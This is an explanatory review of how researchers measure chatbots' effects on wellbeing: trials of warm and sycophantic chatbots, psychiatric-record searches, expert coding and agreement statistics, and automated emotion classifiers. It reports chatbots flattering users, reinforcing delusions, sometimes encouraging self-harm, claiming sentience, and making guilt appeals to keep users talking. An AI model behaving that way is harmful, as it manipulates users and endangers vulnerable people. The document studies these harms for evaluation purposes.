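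Each daily conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, with an AI that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later. The researchers assigned people at random within each study but not between the two, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are less reliable.

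Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Comparing only the two extremes would not have revealed this peak. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama would be at +0.28, roughly halfway between Llama's default style and the +0.5 version.

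### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk's team borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the urge to have more of it. The two usually occur together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play while enjoying it less and less.

The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. On a 100-point scale, engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold versions. To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

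At the end of the month, people who used warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who used cold ones. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not significant. This suggests that repeated use contributes to the effect.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking declined, because sadness that something is over isn't quite the same as an urge to have more of it. The rise also came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI altogether, whereas in earlier weeks the same question had been about a weekend break. The rise could therefore be a reaction to the ending instead of a gradual build-up over the month.

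The researchers also classified individuals by whether their liking and sadness were rising or falling. In 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. This figure is the reciprocal of the difference in risk:

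1 / 23 ≈ 0.043, or about 4 percentage points

The figure was one in 11, or about 9 points, for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. These people were not clinically dependent. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a very slight fall in liking and a very slight rise in sadness were enough for someone to be counted.

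Four weeks of warmth had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into two scores. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average difference, so this null result is much more informative than those from the wristband studies.

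The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. The personal group did about as well as people who had only one session, and the politics group did a little better, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. But debating UK policy with a chatbot seems unlikely to improve emotional health. The politics group may have done better because people who complete a month of daily sessions differ from those who sign up for one, or because a paid daily routine was good for some of them.

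### Who said goodbye

Kirk and colleagues added the goodbye test because they were concerned about bias in self-report. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and 44% chose to say goodbye to their AI instead of finishing immediately. Those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness at parting.

The comparison between warm and cold versions found no significant difference because it averaged the two versions on each side. Goodbyes were most common at +0.5, but the rate was also elevated at −1, which raised the cold average. When the researchers fitted a curve across all five strengths, they found a significant relationship.

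The goodbyes to the coldest version may not have been signs of attachment. Afterwards, 15.8% of the people who said them felt more negative about the AI, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. Perhaps they said something polite and got a cold reply.

The single-session study gives a rough idea of how much manners contribute to goodbyes. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. The 44% rate after a month corresponds to odds of 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 0.79, so the odds after one session would be about 0.39, or a rate of 28%. If so, many people say goodbye to an AI they have just met. Warmth had no detectable effect on goodbyes after a single session.

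### Three weeks of flattery

Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with critical ones and measured the effects immediately. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral version and followed people for three weeks. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. Each participant either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or took only the surveys at the start and end.

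The neutral version presented several points of view without taking sides. Because language models tend to flatter, the researchers ran each of its replies through the model again to remove any approving language. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where approval could do some damage.

People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were more willing to ask friends and family for personal advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The groups didn't differ detectably in general mood or in how understood they felt by other people.

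Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge friends and family less favorably when comparing them with a sycophantic AI. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on correlations between ratings by the same people.

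Lower satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The comparison is between averages over the three weeks, so it doesn't show that satisfaction kept falling. The finding in the title that human interaction feels more "effortful" comes from a different experiment, in which 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot. They then predicted how hard it would be to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, but the experiment didn't measure whether the real conversation took more effort.

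### What researchers saw and what people told them

Ibrahim's team found no difference in the time people spent with others and concluded that the effect was on perception, not behaviour. But participants reported that time themselves. The table separates acts that researchers could observe from those that people only reported.

| Study | Observed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Messages in the chat | Following the advice |
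| Kirk and colleagues | Saying goodbye | Using the AI's information or advice |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Messages in the chat | Time with other people, acting on advice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Personal disclosures in the chat | Depth and intimacy of the conversation |
| *Living with AI Companions* | None | Chatbot use, time with other people |

All the observed acts took place inside the study. The evidence about people's lives outside it comes entirely from questionnaires.

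In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations didn't report deeper or more intimate conversations than people whose chatbot had no memory. But the number of personal disclosures that software detected in their messages rose faster, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16. Both results may be accurate, because someone can mention more facts about themselves without the conversation becoming more intimate. The analysis of disclosure counts was exploratory, and the difference in the average count (3.3 versus 3.0) was not quite statistically significant.

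Phones could provide observations from outside the chat, but most research using phone data has had a different aim. *BALMS* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor mental health, uses three datasets from phones and wearable devices. One covers 782 university students in eight countries for 28 days. The models predict the mood, stress or anxiety that people reported, so their predictions are still judged against self-report.

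In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), Google researchers used a more direct signal, measuring with phone cameras how much people smiled during everyday phone use. The pattern of smiling across the week correlated at 0.92 with national survey data on happiness, but that correlation has only seven data points, one for each day of the week. It suggests that people smile more on the days when they tend to be happier. It does not show that a camera can tell whether one person feels better this month than last.

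Neither study examined the effects of chatbots. A chatbot trial could make simpler use of phones by checking whether people left the house, slept or called a friend, instead of trying to infer their feelings.

### People who leave the study

Dropout can bias any follow-up, because researchers see later results only for people who stay. The average effect on everyone who started is:

(share who stay × effect on them) + (share who leave × effect on them)

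Suppose 90% of people finish a trial and gain one point of wellbeing on average, while the 10% who quit lose nine points. The average effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, but the data from those who finished show a one-point gain.

Equal dropout in every group is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may leave each group. For example, people might quit a warm chatbot because it unsettles them and a cold one because it bores them. Low dropout protects better against this bias. About 95% of participants returned in the trial by Luettgau's team, and 91% of those who began talking to the AI in Kirk's month-long trial reached the end. Akbulut's team lost just under 10% of participants and analysed only those who completed all five sessions.

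In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference between conditions (p = 0.36), but their test statistic gives that p-value only if they compared three groups, presumably the three chatbots. With four groups, the same statistic would give p = 0.56. The group without a chatbot had far less to do, so its lower dropout isn't surprising, but it makes comparisons with that group less secure than comparisons between chatbots.

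Studies lose many more participants over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later, a loss of 63%. Of those it reached, 108 had stopped using the app. Users whom the app had harmed, or who had got what they needed and stopped using it, may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

Even with no dropout, it would be hard to identify a cause from that study. The researchers found that people who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. They interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. But all three measurements came from the same follow-up survey, so the causal order could be different. For example, someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn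 to a chatbot. In the randomised sycophancy trial, the flattering chatbot didn't reduce reported time with others compared with the neutral one, although three weeks may be too short for such an effect to appear.

### Harm in psychiatric records

Trials are also poorly suited to finding rare, severe harm. If none of *n* participants suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a trial of 2,028 people, that is 0.15%, or roughly 1,500 cases per million users. The risk could be higher among people with a serious mental illness, who are probably underrepresented in these trials.

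Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search allowed for misspellings like "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed any disagreements and concluded that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 of them. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania. Some patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

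Health records are useful for judging severity because they describe clinically important events, such as a delusion becoming firmer. They still partly depend on self-report, since clinicians often learn about chatbot use from patients or their families. The notes also aren't transcripts, so they can't show exactly what the chatbot wrote.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this isn't the rate of harm among chatbot users. Many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and clinicians record its use only if they hear about it and think it worth writing down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of the patients used chatbots and that one in ten cases of harm reached the notes. The rate among users would then be:

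380 / 10,800 ≈ 3.5%

That is 50 times higher. The true rate could also be lower than 0.07% if the chatbot made no difference in many of the 38 cases. Mentions of potentially harmful use increased over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among staff.

The records can't prove a cause either, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep very little and spend the night typing to ChatGPT. Their clinical notes would mention both heavy chatbot use and worsening mania, even if the mania came first. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes chatbot use as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes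 that case reports can suggest mechanisms, such as flattery reinforcing a delusion, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The Danish researchers stated that they had not documented a direct causal relationship, but this caution is easily overlooked. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes chatbot use that "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

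In a larger American study that appeared in October 2026, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients after noticing more people with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the researchers judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. It had amplified distorted beliefs that 18 of them already held, and it seemed to have triggered symptoms in only three, who had none before.

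The Danish figure is about five times higher, but it includes other kinds of harm. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions make up 0.02% of those whose records were searched, which is much closer to the American figure. Neither number is a true rate, since both studies missed cases that nobody wrote down.

Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of the affected American patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with about 18% of 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. People in a first episode may be more vulnerable, perhaps because their delusions are still forming. But clinicians may also question new patients more closely about what led up to the episode, and so find more chatbot use that looks harmful.

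Clinics could make future records more informative by asking every patient which chatbots they use, how often and for what, as the case report recommends for psychiatric assessments. Researchers would then know how many patients use chatbots without apparent harm. They could also compare users with similar non-users and check whether heavy use began before or after symptoms got worse.

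## Experts reading and coding conversations

In expert coding, trained people read the conversation itself, which psychiatric notes rarely include, and label its messages using written rules. They might mark whether the chatbot flatters the user or whether the user sounds afraid. Users don't have to wear a sensor or rate their feelings, and the conversations can be years old.

### Writing and testing a codebook

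The coding rules go into a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples of messages that fit and messages that don't. For the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied, one rule might be to label a reply a guilt appeal if the chatbot presents its own suffering as a reason to stay. "I'll be so lonely without you" would count, and "I enjoyed our chat" wouldn't. Without such a rule, one coder might count every sign of affection and another only outright begging.

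Researchers train the coders on practice messages, then have them label a new batch independently. They measure how well the labels match, discuss the messages that caused disagreement and rewrite the unclear rules. After enough rounds, the coders apply the final codebook to the whole collection. The reported agreement should come from messages the coders haven't discussed, because otherwise it partly measures how well they remember the discussion.

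Gueorguieva and colleagues used this procedure to study what AI-written messages of support contain. They started with a list of tactics from research on empathy and social support, and three raters refined it using replies to 101 Reddit posts. The raters added self-disclosure after noticing it in the replies, and dropped endearments and prayers because they were rare. The final codebook had ten tactics that readers can point to in the text, including advice, paraphrasing and validation (telling people their feelings are normal or reasonable).

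All three raters then coded the same 100 replies. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters and is unrelated to the alpha used for questionnaires. They settled disagreements by discussion, and one of them coded the remaining 493 replies alone.

Most of the AI replies paraphrased the person's problem and validated their feelings, then alternated advice and information with more reassurance. This template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from each of three language models, but only 40% of those from people with psychology degrees. As in earlier studies, participants rated the AI replies as more empathic than the human ones (about 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7). Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people like the template, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by giving people the same advice with and without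 it.

### Agreement beyond chance

If distress is rare, two coders can agree on most messages just by labelling nearly everything as not distressed. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 messages as follows.

| | Coder B: distressed | Coder B: not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: distressed** | 10 | 5 |
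| **Coder A: not distressed** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 messages, so observed agreement is 90%. Each coder labels 15 messages as distressed. If they had handed out their labels at random, they would both have chosen "distressed" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of messages and "not distressed" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, which gives:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61

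A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call anything above 0.60 "substantial", but that word can overstate how well the coders agree. In this example, at least one coder saw distress in 20 messages, but both saw it in only 10.

Kappa also depends on how common a label is. If the coders had agreed that 45 messages showed distress and 45 did not, and had disagreed on the last 10, with each coder marking five of them as distressed, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. If they had agreed that 90 messages showed no distress and disagreed on the last 10 in the same way, kappa would be slightly below zero. A low kappa for a rare emotion may therefore mean that the coders had few chances to agree on it.

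For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the most common version, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

### What experts can agree on

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, rated 200 text conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. The conversations came in equal numbers from four datasets. Each dataset had its own questions, covering 21 features in total, and crowdworkers had answered the same questions.

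The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than experts did on 18 of the 21 features. Agreement between experts varied a lot by feature.

| What the experts rated | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 |
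| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's experiences | 0.29 |

Coders can see advice and questions directly in the text. Every coder can see that "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" is a question, even if they disagree about how helpful it is. To rate understanding, coders have to infer what the supporter grasped and how the reply would come across. "Being alone is difficult" could show that the supporter has understood a lonely person, or it could be a platitude. The experts accepted it as weak evidence of understanding.

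Researchers can make an abstract code such as "understanding" more reliable by tying it to something visible, such as whether the reply restates a specific fact from the person's message. But a chatbot can restate every fact and still misunderstand the person, so the new code may be a less valid measure of understanding even though coders agree on it more often.

Crowdworkers seem to have interpreted some questions differently from the experts. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's distress as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others labelled it as validation, encouragement to say more, and a demonstration of understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give supporters credit for meaning well. In one dataset, even after up to an hour of training, the crowdworkers'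 agreement with the experts about exploring the person's experiences was only 0.51.

The experts had little training in these questions, so coders who practiced for several rounds might do better than 0.58. Kumar and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.73 for trained coders using a different scheme for supportive messages. It is less clear how well the results apply to AI, because the supporters in all 200 conversations were human.

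### Clinicians grading ChatGPT

Coders can also judge whether a reply was appropriate, which takes more expertise than spotting a question. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies in conversations involving serious mental health problems, suicide or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o for mental health, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance.

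The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair", but it is raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. Converting it to kappa, which is, requires knowing how many replies the clinicians judged undesirable. At 74% agreement, for example, if each clinician rejected half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.48. If each rejected a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.19.

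Disagreement alone probably didn't create the improvement, because random errors that affect both models' grades equally usually make a real difference look smaller. A bigger concern is that the clinicians may have recognised the new model's style and expected it to be better. OpenAI doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each reply. The graders also belonged to a network of clinicians whose work for OpenAI included writing ideal replies, so they may have favoured a model that wrote the way they would.

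OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. This makes sense for a safety test, because a random sample of conversations would contain very few emergencies. The clinicians graded ChatGPT's conduct, not its emotional impact. A reply that gives a suicidal person a helpline number may be correct and still make them feel dismissed, and the grades wouldn't show this.

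### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. One had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, started with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds of testing. Some codes cover user behavior, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person. Others cover chatbot behavior, such as claiming to be sentient ("This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence.") or telling users that their ideas have historic importance.

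There were too many messages for people to label by hand, so a Gemini model labeled them. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well the message matched each code, from 0 to 10. To check the labels, the researchers took 10 messages the model had flagged and 10 random ones for each code, 560 in total. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Their agreement with each other was 0.61, and the model's agreement with their majority judgment was 0.57.

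The detailed results are less reassuring than those two figures, which suggest that the model was almost as good as a person. Among the 280 random messages, the model found a match in 49 and the human majority in 25, but both found a match in only 19. The model may therefore have made many behaviours look about twice as common as people would have judged them, though this is a rough estimate from 10 random messages per code. Accuracy also varied between codes. Agreement between the model and people was just 0.08 on whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

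For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed, perhaps because someone used a euphemism. After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. That 10% is only about seven cases, and the researchers didn't check every label for the chatbot's answers, so a few errors could change the percentage considerably.

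A sample of conversations chosen because they involved harm is useful for finding out what can go wrong. It shows that chatbots sometimes encouraged suicidal users, and praised users as they came to believe they had supernatural powers or had invented faster-than-light travel. A random sample of the same size would probably contain few or no such conversations. Researchers can also use these cases to decide which behaviours to look for in larger collections, and developers can turn them into tests for new models.

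But the sample can't show how common such harm is. All 19 logs contain signs of delusion because Moore and colleagues left out logs that didn't. One person's log makes up 31% of the messages, and two people's logs make up nearly half, so percentages of all messages mostly reflect the heaviest users. The paper also gives averages across participants, which avoid this problem.

The sample also cannot show which chatbot behaviours caused the harm, because it has no comparison group of unharmed users. For example, Moore and colleagues code summarising what the user has said as a form of sycophancy, and they found it in 36% of the chatbot's messages. But Gueorguieva's team found paraphrasing in at least 95% of the supportive replies from every model they tested. Summarising is therefore common even when nobody is delusional, and Moore and colleagues warn against treating their codes as signs of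 delusion.

The same problem affects the finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already deeply involved may have been more likely to talk about love. A better test would also apply the codes to logs from equally heavy users who reported no harm, with coders who didn't know which group each log came from.

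### When coders agree but are wrong about feelings

The main limitation of coding is that coders judge users' words, which may not reflect their feelings. Suppose a woman's chatbot begs her to stay and she types, "Haha, you're sweet, thanks!" Every coder might label her message as amused and grateful, even if she felt guilty and was just being polite. Coders can therefore agree perfectly, as measured by kappa, and still be wrong about how a user felt.

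In 50 of the conversations in Kumar's study, the partner describing a problem wasn't human, so nobody could be hurt by the supporter's replies. The experts still agreed well about whether supporters in those conversations gave unwanted advice (0.69) or shifted the focus to themselves (0.70).

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) compared people's labels for their own emotions with those of outside coders. In the study, 179 participants chatted with what they thought were customer service bots, which humans were secretly operating. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first of their 12 conversations. Three coders labelled the same messages. The coders' agreement with each other was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with the participants averaged only 0.21.

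The coders agreed almost perfectly about gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96. But of the messages that either a coder or the participant labelled as grateful, 56% got the label only from the coder. The coders were probably reacting to phrases like "thank you", which people also write out of habit. For fear and relief, more than 70% of the labels came only from the participants, who apparently felt things they didn't put into words.

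The participants' labels weren't perfect either. Participants had no training in using them, and they labelled their first conversation only after finishing all 12, which took about an hour and a half, so some may have forgotten how they felt. Some of the disagreement was also about vocabulary. Coders often used the label "desire" when a customer wanted something, but few people would say they felt desire when asking about a refund.

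Writers and readers can disagree about which emotions a text expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions expressed in 729 of their own social media posts. Agreement between the writers and outside readers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did slightly better, with an average accuracy score of 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for readers who had less in common with the writer.

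Expertise doesn't necessarily help coders judge how a reply felt to the person who received it. In one of Kumar's datasets, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. Pairs of experts agreed moderately well with each other about whether a reply would make someone feel understood (0.60) or cared for (0.55). But the experts' median agreement with the recipients was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers.

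This doesn't prove that crowdworkers are better at sensing how people feel. Kumar and colleagues point out that recipients and crowdworkers may both have given generous ratings to be nice. Crowdworkers would then have a higher weighted kappa with recipients, because experts' lower scores reduce their kappa even if they rank the replies in the same order as the recipients. Comparing the rankings would help separate these explanations.

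In the trial of physical-activity coaches, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a language model rated the empathy in 237 conversations. People found the chatbot more useful when it expressed more emotional warmth, but the correlation was only 0.25. Warmth had correlations of about 0.15 with people's confidence and their intention to follow the advice. A high empathy rating is therefore a poor predictor of how much a particular person benefited. The weak correlations don't show that the ratings were wrong, though, because the questions people answered on these three measures weren't about feelings.

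Some of the gap may come from the readers rather than the text. *Reading between the lines* (2026) concludes that words alone can support accurate judgements of emotion, although people may not make full use of them. More skilled coders might therefore judge emotions more accurately, but they still couldn't detect a feeling that left no trace in the text.

Coding can still help compare the effects of different replies, even if many individual labels are wrong. Labat and colleagues told the operators to steer about a third of the conversations towards a bad ending, and 73.5% of the messages that coders labelled as angry came from those conversations. The labels therefore varied with how the operators behaved. However, coders who see an operator being rude may expect the customer to be angry and read an ambiguous message as angry. Researchers could check for this by having a second group of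 coders read only the customers' messages. These coders would miss some sarcasm, but if they also found more anger in the badly handled conversations, the difference would have to come from what the customers wrote.

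## Automated classifiers and simulated users

Human coders can read thousands of conversations, but not millions. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so a company that wants to know how many of its users seem lonely or attached has to use software. Increasingly, that software is a language model given a written rule much like those in a human coder's codebook.

### From a prompt to a label

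*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI built to find emotional cues in conversations. Each one uses a language model to answer a question. The "Pet Name" classifier, for example, checks whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey", "sweetie" or "baby".

The model receives part of a conversation and judges one marked message, using earlier messages only for context. It must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The instructions tell it to ignore any fiction or image prompts that the user wants help with, and allow it to answer "no" if a message is too short to judge. In the paper's sample conversation, a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and it replies "Neat!" The correct answer for Pet Name is "no", even though the user sounds fond of ChatGPT.

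The classifiers run in two stages, which saves computation. Five broad ones first check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. The other 20, including Pet Name, are narrower, and each runs only if a related broad classifier has returned "yes". Otherwise the software records a "no". If ChatGPT called someone "honey" in a cheerful chat about soup, Pet Name would probably not run, and the pet name would not be counted.

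One positive message is enough for the whole conversation to count as positive. A user's score is the share of their conversations that do.

Pet Name and five other classifiers cover only what the chatbot writes. Most of the rest cover the user's words, such as requests for comfort, so they come closer to emotional impact but still don't measure it. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, but the paper doesn't give error rates. Phang and colleagues treat the results as a description of broad patterns, not precise readings of individual chats.

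### Three million conversations

The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered all the classifiers more often, and some, including Pet Name, more than twice as often.

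Even among power users, a small group accounted for much of the emotional use. The researchers looked at about 6,000 power users who mostly used English. Most classifiers rarely or never activated for most of these users, but they activated regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

An average can easily hide such people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of users have emotional conversations half of the time and everyone else has them 0.5% of the time:

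(0.01 × 0.50) + (0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.01

If everyone chats equally often, only 1% of all conversations are emotional, and half of those come from one user in a hundred.

The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. Responding was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. The respondents may therefore not have been typical voice users.

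The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people. People who called ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the classifiers for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This is some evidence of convergent validity, but the comparison is between people, so it doesn't show that the classifiers are right about a particular conversation.

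### The 28-day trial

In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice chats 3 to 10 times as often as text chats. This could mean that voice makes conversations more emotional, or that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial that helps to separate these explanations. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

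When people were randomly assigned to use voice or text, there was no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. ChatGPT's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than with either voice. The earlier gap therefore probably arose because people who choose voice differ from those who choose text.

The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, but the people talking to it didn't clearly produce more themselves. Classifying only ChatGPT's messages would mostly have confirmed that it followed its instructions.

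The main outcomes were questionnaire scores for loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. On average, people finished the month less lonely but socialising less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. People who spent more time using it tended to be lonelier and to socialise less at the end, and the heaviest users became more dependent. But people chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more.

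After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent, and reported less problematic use, than people who used text. This advantage shrank with longer use. Longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than longer use of text. These adjusted results are less reliable than a plain comparison of the randomised groups, because the version people got may have affected how long they talked. The researchers also estimated time from the gaps between messages, which probably misses some of the time people spent typing.

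Only 39% of the people recruited (981 of 2,539) completed the trial, compared with more than 90% in the trials by Kirk's and Luettgau's teams. People who disliked the daily chats or found them upsetting may be missing from the results.

The trial also compared the classifiers with self-reports. People who had reported more loneliness at the start triggered the classifiers more often, but those who had reported more emotional dependence or problematic use early in the study did not. The classifiers may be worse at detecting dependence than loneliness, or dependent people may not show it in their messages.

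### Why long chats produce more false positives

A classifier that checks every message has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags a fraction *p* of messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages as emotional, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is about 10% in a conversation of 10 messages and 63% in one of 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could look more emotional even if they weren't.

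Phang and colleagues tested a correction on the trial data. Instead of asking whether any message was positive, they calculated the chance of finding a positive one in a random draw of *K* messages. For a conversation with *N* messages, *m* of them positive, the score is:

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* messages from *a*. If one of a conversation's 100 messages is positive and 10 are drawn, the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to other people's, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. However, the correction reduces the effect of a single genuine "sweetie" just as much as that of a single false positive.

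This problem mainly affects the trial. For the 3 million conversations, the model classified each conversation in a single pass, so errors on separate messages couldn't add up in the same way. A longer conversation still gives the model more text to misread, and is also more likely to contain a genuine cue.

### How users' tone changed with Claude

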